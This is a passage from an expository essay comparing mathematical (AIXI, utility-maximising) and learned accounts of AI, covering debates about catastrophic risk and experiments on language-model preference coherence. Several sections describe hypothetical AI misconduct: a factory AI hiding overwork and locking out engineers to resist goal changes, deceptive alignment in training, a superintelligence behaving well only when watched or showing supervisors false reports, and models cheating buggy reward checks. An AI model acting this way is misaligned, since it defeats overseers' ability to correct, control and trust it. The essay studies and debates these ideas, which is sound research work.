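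A predictor's complexity can also come from its training data, as most of GPT-3's did. Legg's theorem applies to the finished predictor, so a compact theory could still explain how training produces one.

### AIXI's dependence on its prior

The weights 2^−ℓ depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This makes little difference for prediction, because a fixed-length translator can convert programs from one language to the other, so changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

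They construct a prior (a set of starting probabilities) that makes AIXI obey almost any rule of conduct. The prior mixes two hypotheses in the proportion 1 to ε, where ε is small. Under the first, the world behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. Under the second, the world always behaves normally. An agent that follows the rule sees the same things under both hypotheses, so its experience never changes the proportion. If rewards are scaled between 0 and 1, the agent expects a reward of at most ε/(1 + ε) from breaking the rule. If ε is 0.01, the agent will follow the rule as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so. In a game that rewards correctly predicted bits, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts correctly a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

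The same construction undermines Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI gets the highest score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. On a test with a different prior, it can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

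Leike and Hutter consider their priors unnatural and would like a definition of a natural programming language that excludes them, but the main attempt they describe failed. More exploration would help an agent overcome a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that explores enough to overcome any prior, and it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

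This result is a bigger problem for the hope of a compact theory than Legg's is. Two copies of AIXI with the same formula and reward can behave completely differently if they start with different beliefs, and experience may not make their behavior converge. Predicting what such an agent will do therefore requires knowing what it believed at the start. In a trained network, those beliefs depend on the data and the training process.

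### What pretraining approximates

Pretraining can itself be described as an approximation to an ideal predictor. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that a piece of human writing is *x*, and *s*(*x*) the probability that a model gives it. The model's average error is a fixed amount, which measures how unpredictable human writing is, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ *r*(*x*) × log(*r*(*x*)/*s*(*x*)).

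The divergence is zero only if the model's probabilities match those of human writing. Suppose people finish a certain sentence with "tea" and "coffee" equally often, and a model gives these words probabilities of 90% and 10%. The model's average error is 1.74 bits. A perfect predictor would still average 1 bit. The divergence is the remaining 0.74 bits, which is the only part training can reduce.

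Minimising this error can produce Bayesian reasoning without anyone programming it. Suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin with two heads. After three heads in a row, the probability that the coin has two heads is 8/9, so the probability of another head is 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 94%. A network that predicts these sequences as well as possible must output that number. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives the general result. If each training sequence comes from a randomly chosen source, the predictor with the lowest average error weights every source by its probability given the sequence so far. If the sources are all possible programs, weighted by 2 to the minus their length, that predictor is Solomonoff's. On this account, a language model that picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt is inferring which source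 generated them.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor directly. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output. Solomonoff's predictor cannot be computed, so they could not compare the networks with it. They therefore also trained networks on simpler sources, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, because the Bayes-optimal predictor for these sources can be computed. The largest transformer, the type of network used in language models, matched that predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols the transformers failed, and an older design called an LSTM did best. Transformers trained on the random programs also became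 slightly more accurate on unfamiliar tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that one could see large language models' ability to learn from their prompts as a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes this on the ground that a model can predict a sequence better without getting any closer to the mechanism that generated it. The digits of π, for example, look statistically random, but a short program can print them. A proper test would compare sequences with similar statistics whose shortest programs differ in length.

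Real training also stops short of the minimum, and a network with a good average score can still predict very badly on a rare source. Suppose a network's average error over a whole sequence exceeds the ideal predictor's by η bits. Its predictions are only slightly worse when averaged over sources in their training proportions. But Li and Teng prove that for a source that supplies a fraction *w* of the training sequences, the extra squared error can add up to roughly η/*w*. If η is 0.01 and the source supplies one sequence in a million, that is 10,000, while the corresponding limit for the ideal predictor is about 20. In their construction, one source always begins with an opening after which the network guesses at random, and the opening is so rare in training that this hardly affects the average. This is a worst case, and a trained network need not come near it.

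Language models have failed one direct test of Bayesian reasoning. An experimenter shows a model a list of coin tosses and asks for the chance that the next one is heads. The model then adds tosses sampled from its own predictions, and the experimenter asks again. A Bayesian who thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant will give the same answer on average, because the added tosses provide no new information. In 2024 Falck and colleagues found that the answers of GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B drifted consistently, especially on longer sequences, according to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025).

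Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but not predictions nearly as accurate as a Bayesian's. *Position* (2026) warns that the results can depend on the prompt and on a mismatch between the data and the model. Order usually matters in ordinary text, so a model may infer a trend from a list that the experimenter considers shuffled. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) accepts the finding and proposes a way to stabilise a model's beliefs. The mathematical picture suggests that the drift should shrink as models become more capable, but the experiment cannot test this because all three models date from 2023.

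### Searching for an answer and having learned it

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI work out each answer when they need it, whereas a trained network has learned most of its answers in advance. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge calls these direct and amortised optimisation, and describes direct optimisers as "AIXI-like planners". A direct optimiser is like a driver with a map, who can find a way to any address but has to plan each trip. An amortised optimiser is like a commuter who has learned the way to work and no longer needs to plan it. If the office moves, the driver can plan the new trip as before, but the commuter has to learn a new route.

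Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* applies this distinction to the common assumption that an AI's goals are independent of its intelligence. Orthogonality in design means that people could build an AGI to pursue any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that one AGI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating, which is possible if its world-model, planner and reward function are separate. With separate parts, the planner has to search through possible actions every time, and the world-model must cover many things irrelevant to the current reward. A learned policy needs only one pass through the network and can exploit patterns that recur in its tasks, but it may do badly if someone changes the reward.

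On the learned picture, this could explain why a capable system might contain no goal that anyone could read or replace. A network that always pursues the same reward gains little by storing it separately, though a general planner is more useful to a system whose goals change often. Many systems combine the two methods. DeepMind's AlphaGo used trained networks to suggest Go moves and judge positions, and searched ahead from the suggested moves. Developers can also train a network on the results of a search, so that it learns to produce them directly. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers does more computing at run time, although a learned network still produces every step.

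### What competence implies about a world-model

Two theorems show that an agent able to cope with enough changes must have learned a good deal about how its environment works. Language models face one such change, switching goals, because people ask them for thousands of different things.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment that experimenters can alter. The experimenters can fix a variable, change it by some rule or hide it from the agent, and they tell the agent what they have done. The agent's regret is the difference between the highest expected utility it could have achieved and the expected utility of its choice. If the regret is small across a large set of alterations, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of the environment, and the model is exact if the regret is zero.

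Levine illustrates the proof with a choice between two treatments. To put numbers on it, suppose that drug A cures 60% of all patients, that drug B works only on patients with a certain gene, and that a medical program scores a point for each cure. The experimenters gradually raise the share of patients with the gene, and the program switches from A to B when the share reaches 75%. The program must rate the two drugs equally at that point, so 0.75 × *q* = 0.6, where *q* is B's cure rate among patients with the gene. The program therefore acts as if *q* were 80%. The proof repeats this step until it has recovered the whole model.

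That theorem leaves out decisions that change the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers them by studying agents that can see the full state of their environment and have to reach goals that take several steps. If an agent does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of these goals, its policy encodes the probability of each change that an action might cause, and the paper includes algorithms for extracting these probabilities. Levine notes that for goals made of *n* sub-goals in sequence, the error in each probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, even for agents that usually fail, so making the sequences four times as long halves the error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with hidden information and chance.

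Neither theorem shows whether any part of the agent represents this model, or how. An enormous table of actions would pass the same tests, and the same algorithm would extract the same model from it.

Both theorems also assume that the experimenters know what the agent is trying to achieve. Otherwise, they could not distinguish its beliefs from its goals by watching its behaviour. A walker who takes an umbrella may expect rain, or may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet.

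## What each picture predicts about danger and about how advanced AI arrives

The best-known forecast of catastrophe from AI comes from the mathematical picture and rests on a few premises about agents with goals. Most people who start from the learned picture accept that the conclusion follows from these premises, but they doubt that the premises describe a network trained on human data, and they worry about different dangers.

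### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Expected-utility maximisation makes this plausible, because the calculation is the same whatever numbers the utility function contains. If a programmer reverses the scoring in a strong chess program, the program will search just as hard for ways to lose. We therefore can't infer from an AI's intelligence that its goals are decent. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce.

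Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the power-seeking theorems partly formalise it.

Resistance to correction follows from the same reasoning. Suppose an AI runs a factory, cares only about output, and expects to make 1,000 machines a year. The engineers notice that it is overworking the staff and want to change its goal so that it also values their rest, which would reduce output to 700. The AI judges this change by its present goal, as Gandhi judges the pill, and so counts it as a loss of 300 machines a year. It has a reason to hide the overwork or lock the engineers out, even without malice or fear of death. If it is too weak to succeed, its best course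 is to cooperate and stay in operation. Good behaviour from a weak system would then be little evidence of how a stronger one would behave, and a system that could overpower everyone would have a reason to do so.

The argument is most convincing for goals that concern the distant future. An agent that wants to finish one small task by noon gains little from taking over the world. The argument also assumes that the agent cares about outcomes and not about its own conduct, which the theorems on rational preference do not establish.

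### Grown systems and the analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) applies this forecast to systems that nobody designed. They mean the title literally. A *Book Review* on LessWrong explains that "it" means superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques. The reviewer agrees with the claim but would add "probably" before "dies".

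The early planners expected to write an AI's goal themselves, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers now grow AIs instead of crafting them, so there is no line of code where anyone could write an ethical principle. Because many different goals could produce the same training scores, they expect the goal that emerges to be alien. Instrumental convergence then applies to that goal.

Their main analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more descendants, but it produced people who want sweet food, sex and company, and few who want as many descendants as possible. In our ancestors' environment, these desires tended to lead to descendants. Now artificial sweeteners and contraception let people satisfy some of them without that result. Similarly, an AI that developers reward for being helpful might come to want something that merely accompanied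 helpfulness in training, and might pursue it in unforeseen ways once it has more options.

The comparison between evolution and AI training is loose in some respects. Natural selection could influence people's desires only through genes, one generation at a time, while gradient descent changes the weights that produce the behaviour. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), Byrnes prefers to say that evolution designed a learning algorithm, including its rewards, which then runs during each person's life. Developers who use reinforcement learning normally write the reward themselves rather than finding it by blind search, as evolution did. The human case does show that optimising for an outcome can produce a mind that doesn't want that outcome, but a single example can't show how often this happens in neural networks.

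People also cite human evolution as a reason to expect AI to arrive suddenly, because our ancestors went from stone tools to spaceflight very quickly by evolutionary standards. In the scenario called the sharp left turn, an AI's abilities likewise spread quickly to new domains while its behaviour diverges from human values. The AI researcher Quintin Pope won a first prize of $50,000 in 2023 for an essay arguing against this scenario, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. One reason to doubt the scenario is that the human leap depended on culture. Genes cannot transmit what an individual learns, so most learning died with the learner until culture allowed people to pass it on, which produced an enormous gain. Language models already start from humanity's written record, so they have no equivalent gain left to make.

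Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing. She pointed out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AIs by hand, and asked why the book spends so long on how developers build present systems if the danger comes from the nature of superintelligence. A defender of the book answered that there are two separate problems. The first is that an agent may not keep its original goals as it learns to think better, which careful design might have solved. The second is that with deep learning, developers do not choose the goals in the first place, and this made Yudkowsky more pessimistic. This answer explains what changed in the argument, but it also makes the argument depend more on how much control training gives developers over a model's goals.

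### What training on human data leads people to expect

The milder forecast is based on what a network learns from human writing. Byrnes is pessimistic about future AI, but in *Foom & Doom 2* he grants that when a language model learns to behave like people, it also acquires the human-like desires, habits and beliefs that underlie the behaviour. Such a model would not have a goal drawn at random from all possible goals.

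Nora Belrose and Pope added an argument about control in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They called AIs "white boxes" because developers can read and change every weight. They argued that if part of a network were used for secret plotting, gradient descent would tend to repurpose that part to improve the score. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, as Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*.

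Byrnes replied that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. Belrose answered that her and Pope's argument covers any AI whose weights developers adjust directly, whether or not it resembles a language model. She thought that even without that access, people would be in a better position with an AI than with other humans, because they can run many controlled experiments on it. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objected that having the weights is very far from understanding what goes on in them. Gradient descent doesn't need anyone to understand the weights, which supports Belrose and Pope's argument. But it responds only to differences that affect the training score, so it won't remove a hidden motive that never affects the score unless the motive takes up capacity the network could use for something else.

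If the milder premises hold, the dangers are mostly familiar ones:

- People misuse AI, for example to make biological weapons or to keep a dictator in power.
- A model behaves badly in a context unlike its training. Byrnes mentions the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made.
- Developers reward the wrong thing. In early reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, some of the training environments had bugs, and models succeeded by cheating.
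- Firms and governments hand one decision after another to AIs because they are cheaper or faster, until people can no longer take the decisions back. No AI has to plan this.

Some of these could still be catastrophic, but they usually leave people time to notice and respond. One reader of Byrnes's essay expected customers to refuse unsafe agents, and companies and watchdogs to spend years finding and fixing mistakes before superintelligence arrived.

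Byrnes thinks this process can make a model look better without removing the danger. Suppose half of a pretrained model's behaviour is reliably kind, 5% is kind only until betrayal would benefit the model, and the remaining 45% is rude or confused. Training on people's ratings removes the rude and confused part, leaving behaviour that is about 91% reliably kind and 9% treacherous. The model looks much better, but the ratio of treachery to kindness is still one to ten, because raters can't tell the two apart. He expects reinforcement learning on results to raise the treacherous share, since it rewards whatever succeeds, and he cites heavy users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

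Someone can reject the mathematical picture and still expect serious danger. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) takes animals as the model of general intelligence and criticises the decision-theoretic approach to AI. He argues that even a robot waiter would need autonomy, creativity, its own motivation and lifelong learning to be useful, and that these attributes would also enable it to deceive and disobey. He thinks the most people can hope for is "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, roughly the standard we expect of decent people and trained animals.

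Minai compares adding values after pretraining to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He would teach values in stages from the beginning, as parents do with children. He does not expect human training data to make AI safe, though. The future agents he envisions would have bodies, senses and needs unlike ours, and might have values we can't comprehend. A lifetime of learning could also weaken whatever good behaviour they started with.

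### Two ways to accomplish impressive feats

Byrnes has tried to explain how today's language models could be about as decent as they seem while superintelligence turns out ruthless. By ruthless he means willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever that helps it, and indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. His 2026 essay starts from the point that an AI that founds a company and runs it for years, or invents a new field of science, can't have chosen its actions at random. Its success needs an explanation, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

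Consequentialism here means choosing actions by searching for those that bring about a wanted future state, not the ethical theory. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work this way. They search for whatever maximises an objective, and often find something their programmers didn't want. One program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Byrnes argues that this kind of search makes harmless-sounding aims dangerous. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to maximise the probability that the human is happy, which the AI could achieve by drugging people against their will.

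The other explanation is imitative learning, in which an AI learns to produce what a human would produce in the same context. During pretraining, seeing that the next letter is "a" directly makes the model more likely to write "a". People don't learn this way. In Byrnes's example, someone who sees Ahmed stand in a queue and then get ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but still has to want some before joining the queue. A person without social instincts would treat everything other people do as information about how to get what they want, whereas a language model copies the behaviour itself. Since most people are not ruthless, a model that imitates them isn't ruthless by default either.

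Byrnes credits imitation with nearly all of current models' ability. He illustrates this in *Foom & Doom 2* with figures he admits are partly made up. A network with random weights would write a certain difficult proof with probability 10^−50. Pretraining raises the probability to 0.1%, training on ratings raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Pretraining supplies 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten, or about 95%. But this count understates the practical importance of the later stages, because a model that finds the proof 30% of the time is far more useful than one that finds it once in a thousand attempts.

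Byrnes holds that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know. Humanity doesn't have this limit, since it invented language, science and industry with the same brain design people had in Pleistocene Africa and with nobody supplying the answers. AIs that could do the same would be enormously valuable, so he argues that developers will keep trying to build them. They will either find a new kind of AI that relies on consequentialism, which is what Byrnes expects, or change language models until those rely on it too. In both cases he expects the AI to be ruthless by default.

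"By default" is an important qualification. Evolution gave people social instincts, and Byrnes is trying to find a reward function that would do something similar for AI. He thinks a solution probably exists but that nobody has found it.

His two explanations may not be the only ones. When a reader asked how he knew there were no others, he named conventional programming as another possibility but doubted that it could lead to superintelligence. He added that if there were another approach, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is weak support for a premise the whole argument depends on. Another reader mentioned that people change their minds after many kinds of surprising observations, which looks like neither imitation nor a dangerous form of consequentialism.

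Readers also questioned the step from consequentialism to ruthlessness. One pointed out that a planner ranks plans by an internal score, which could depend on learned concepts such as obedience or promise-keeping, so seizing resources might score badly. The reader also noted that a long search may find plans that score as obedient without being so, perhaps including one that shows the supervisor a false report. But a planner misled by errors in its world-model will also fail at ordinary tasks, so the reader suggested that the methods developers need for competent planning may make social goals more reliable too.

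### Whether an imitator could invent

The most persistent objection to Byrnes was that people invented writing, so a good enough imitator of people would invent similar things. If language models can't, the objector argued, they are poor imitators, and imitation itself is not the obstacle.

Byrnes answered by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world and left to run for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks present language models could not make progress comparable to humanity's since 30,000 BC. They would have to store their discoveries somewhere, and one option is the text they read while working. But he doubts that a model trained before the invention of linear algebra could learn matrices, determinants, eigenvectors and the rest from notes alone and answer hard questions about them.

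The other option is to keep updating the models' weights, which requires some way to select which new ideas to keep. If the models train on whatever seems right to them, Byrnes expects their mistakes to accumulate until the whole system produces nonsense. A selection process that works would have to test ideas against results, so it would be consequentialist. Over centuries, what the models had learned from people would make up a shrinking share of their knowledge, and their decency would diminish with it.

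Byrnes also separates copying what a person knows from copying how the person learns. A language model can imitate a hypothetical person, Joe, as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate Joe's learning process well enough to apply it to a subject that nobody has invented yet.

The objector accepted much of this, but noted that human inventors test their ideas against results, yet social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. He asked whether a model could acquire that combination by imitation and then continue learning from there. Another reader thought it more than 50% likely that developers could preserve a good character by training for it repeatedly, with the model interpreting each new experience in light of its existing values. Byrnes asked where the training data for those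 updates would come from. He suspects that many people assume somebody will solve continual learning without looking closely at how.

Much then depends on whether overseers can reward decency as reliably as success. One reader doubted that ruthlessness works, since people who only pretend to care about their friends tend to lose them, and an AI's overseers can see everything it does. Byrnes replied that a superintelligence could work out what its overseers would look for and do that whenever they might be watching. The sealed box shows that open-ended progress requires some test against the world, but whether that test erodes everything else a system has learned depends on what else its developers keep rewarding.

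### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, agree with Byrnes that agents trained to plan over the long term are dangerous. But they argue that an advanced imitation learner would very probably not cause human extinction. Hutter invented AIXI, so he knows the mathematical picture well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction, so an AI that did both would be a very poor imitation of a human. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from the people it copies, so a claim that it will kill everyone needs careful support at every step.

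Most of the paper answers six arguments that something inside an imitator could take over. In one of them, Yudkowsky argues that predicting people well requires decisions about what to think about, that these decisions serve the goal of accuracy, and that control over humanity would serve that goal too. Cohen and Hutter reply that a component that directs attention has only ever affected the computation it belongs to, which ends when the prediction comes out. The component needs only a model of that computation to explain its experience. A model in which its choices also affect the outside world would need extra parts to describe effects it has never observed, so the component has no reason to believe in those effects.

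Another argument adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training in order to pursue its own goal later. In an imitator, a scheming component might approve accurate predictions throughout training so that gradient descent does not change it. But Cohen and Hutter argue that a component that always approves contributes nothing. Gradient descent would tend to repurpose the component's weights for something more useful, and the component could not prevent this, because approving is the only thing it can safely do. Cohen and Hutter concede that the argument is not conclusive and depends on how developers build the network.

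Their other four replies are shorter:

- An imitator of humans must contain some ability to reason from ends to means, but producing a plan inside the network does not carry it out.
- "Do this as well as possible" may be simpler to describe than "do this as a human would". But no human in the training data ever took over the world to make sure of finishing a task, so the data distinguish the two.
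- A model that is writing a story about a superintelligence will give the character plans only as good as a human author's, and those would not work in the real world.
- Paul Christiano suggested that a predictor might come to suspect that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data, in order to slip in a harmful "mistake" at the right moment. A hypothesis with the same data and no such beings is simpler.

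The argument is strongest for a faithful imitation of one person. In 2018 Yudkowsky raised the problem that people can only check the resemblances they can detect. An AI that passes every test a human can devise may still differ from a human in ways that nobody notices. A million fast copies of a faithful imitation would also be in a very different position from any individual. Byrnes remarks that Stalin, a single human-level intelligence, gained dictatorial control over 200 million people. Developers also don't stop at imitation, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their conclusion does not extend to agents trained to be as competent as possible.

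### Whether present models count as evidence

One defender of the pessimistic forecast argued that present models, even if they behave well, provide almost no data relevant to it. The forecast concerns systems that can, like humans, plot privately to bring about a future they want. The defender argued that if language models cannot do this, they are harmless, but for the same reason they cannot invent whole new fields. Studying them would then tell us as little about superintelligence as studying the neurology of gorillas would tell us about winning a debate on moral philosophy. The defender feared that a researcher would correctly conclude that language models are safe, then remove the limitation with a small design change and never reconsider the conclusion.

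A critic replied that this gets the burden of proof backwards, because language models exist while the feared systems are speculation from first principles. That speculation would need its own justification before it could override observation. Another participant thought the defender had overlooked a middle case. He gave about a 15% probability to AIs that can automate research but can plan only by writing out their reasoning where people can read it. Such systems would be very powerful but unable to scheme in private.

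A separate discussion took up the charge that the forecast can't be tested. Instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for almost any goal, and models often misjudge their own abilities. A sceptic argued that some models should therefore overestimate their power and attempt a takeover, or at least be found considering one. A defender answered that current models are worse than humans at steering the future and have less consistent preferences. He said that parts of the theory would be falsified if developers built a superintelligence that could obviously take over and it did not, even though they had not done a great deal of work to prevent it.

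The sceptic objected that if finding something would support a theory, not finding it must count against the theory. Suppose someone thinks the pessimistic theory is 50% likely to be true, and that the chance of finding signs of scheming in present models is 60% if it is true and 30% if it is false. Finding such signs would raise the theory's probability to 67%, so finding none must lower it, in this case to 36%. A defender can avoid this only by saying that the theory doesn't make scheming in present models more likely, but then finding scheming wouldn't support the theory either.

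People disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. A comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* complained that Belrose and Pope never made clear whether they meant AI far cleverer than the cleverest humans or language models not much cleverer than us. The commenter was very optimistic about the language models.

Byrnes has been more specific than most pessimists about which results would confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks from random weights, and got a system that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. He might be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the pretrained model had, say, a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing. He adds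 that being confused is weaker than changing his mind. Researchers could look for all of these results before anyone builds a superintelligence, and could also test whether dishonesty increases with the amount of reinforcement learning.

### Predictions that differ

The forecasts also differ on timing. Byrnes thinks that anyone who can build an AI able to do everything a smart adult can do over months and years will have superintelligence within one or two years at most, if they don't have it already. A developer with one AI as capable as von Neumann could run a million copies at superhuman speed and have them share knowledge. If progress is gradual instead, many imperfect products will come first.

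The table states each picture in a fairly pure form. Byrnes would accept most of the right-hand column for the language models of 2026 and most of the middle column for what comes after them, so in each row it matters how AI changes as well as what it is like now.

| Question | Mathematical picture | Learned picture |
|---|---|---|
| How consistent are a model's preferences? | They come closer to a single utility function as the model becomes more capable. | They depend on context and wording, and greater capability need not unify them. |
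| What do failures look like? | The model competently pursues a wrong goal and hides this when hiding helps. | The model makes erratic mistakes, copies human faults, or exploits whatever its training rewarded by accident. |
| What does training on a narrow task change? | It changes the model's skill at that task. A model that already has a goal may play along and keep it. | It can change behaviour in unrelated areas, because the examples push the model towards a different persona. |
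| Can researchers find a goal separate from the model's knowledge? | Yes, at least in highly capable systems, along with a planner that serves it. | Probably not. Dispositions and knowledge are spread through the same weights. |
| Where do new abilities come from? | They come from search, planning and reinforcement learning, which can go far beyond human data. | They come mainly from human data, which later training selects from and refines. |
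| How does powerful AI arrive? | It arrives suddenly, after an insight or once AIs can improve themselves. | It arrives gradually, as data, computing power and deployment grow. |

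## Experiments on consistency: do language models choose and err like agents with one goal?

On the mathematical picture, the choices of more capable models should fit a single utility function more closely, and their failures should look more like the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Since 2025, researchers have tested both predictions on language models. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they use the word "coherence" for different things:

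- In decision theory, preferences are coherent if they fit a single utility function.
- Some philosophers also expect coherent preferences to carry over to new options. Someone who prefers a week in Rome to a new bicycle should still prefer Rome if the hotel gets better.
- Error-incoherence concerns mistakes, not preferences. It is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts and not from a consistent mistake.

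A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a chess player who always wants to win but blunders differently each game has coherent preferences but high error-incoherence.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two of these at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They tested 23 models, 18 with publicly available weights and five without, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

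The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about each one. A program therefore chose which pairs to ask about next, favouring those whose outcomes seemed about equally attractive and had appeared in few questions so far.

A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. If outcome *x* has mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

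Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1, a horse has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 1. The model should then choose the kayak about 76% of the time. A program finds the means and variances that best fit the answers. The test is whether they also predict answers that the program has not seen.

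These predictions became more accurate as models became larger and more capable, and circular preferences became rarer. In the largest models, three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three such questions are circular. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows no cycles, and 500 outcomes contain more than 20 million triples, so even a rate just under 1% would leave about 200,000 cycles. Many of these may come from chance variation in choices between nearly equal options, which would not give a trader a reliable way to make money.

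Three further tests gave similar trends:

- The utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results. This also held for events whose probabilities the model had to work out for itself, such as an election.
- In 20 small scenarios, larger models valued intermediate states more in line with what those states were likely to lead to. The effect disappeared when the scenarios had unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.
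- When a question allowed a free answer, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

These results are the best evidence that language models move towards the mathematical ideal as they improve. They support the mathematical picture less on where the values come from. The fitted utilities of different companies' models became more alike as the models became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, a utility function summarises dispositions that came from human data, which fits the learned picture. Nobody would have deliberately chosen some of these values. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference if asked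 directly.

One trend arguably goes against the ideal of a consistent agent. Mazeika and colleagues offered models 1,000 dollars now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months. The choices of larger models fitted a hyperbolic curve better, in which the value of money *n* months away is divided by 1 + *kn* for some constant *k*. They treat this as a sign that large models give considerable weight to the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting is a well-known form of inconsistency. If *k* is 0.2, an agent prefers 1,000 dollars now to 1,100 next month, since 1,100/1.2 is only 917. It also prefers 1,100 dollars in 13 months to 1,000 in 12, but will change its mind when the 12 months are up. An agent with the constant discount factor of standard reinforcement learning would never reverse its choice like this.

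### Options that get better by degrees

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubted that a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes shows much about values. They asked whether a model's preferences carry over when one of the options improves. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer A+, a better version of A, to B.

The experimenters took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write three worse and three better versions of each. This made ladders of seven rungs, which might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. People checked the ladders and identified 35 that needed revision. Another model, GPT-5.5, then had to recover the intended order in several tests, and 100 of 146 ladders passed. Each model tested chose between every rung and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and statement,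 the experimenters plotted how often the model chose the ladder's option at each rung. A curve passes if it never falls from one rung to the next better one. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produces 3,000 curves.

On average, only 59.5% of the curves passed. The table gives the results for models tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
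|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

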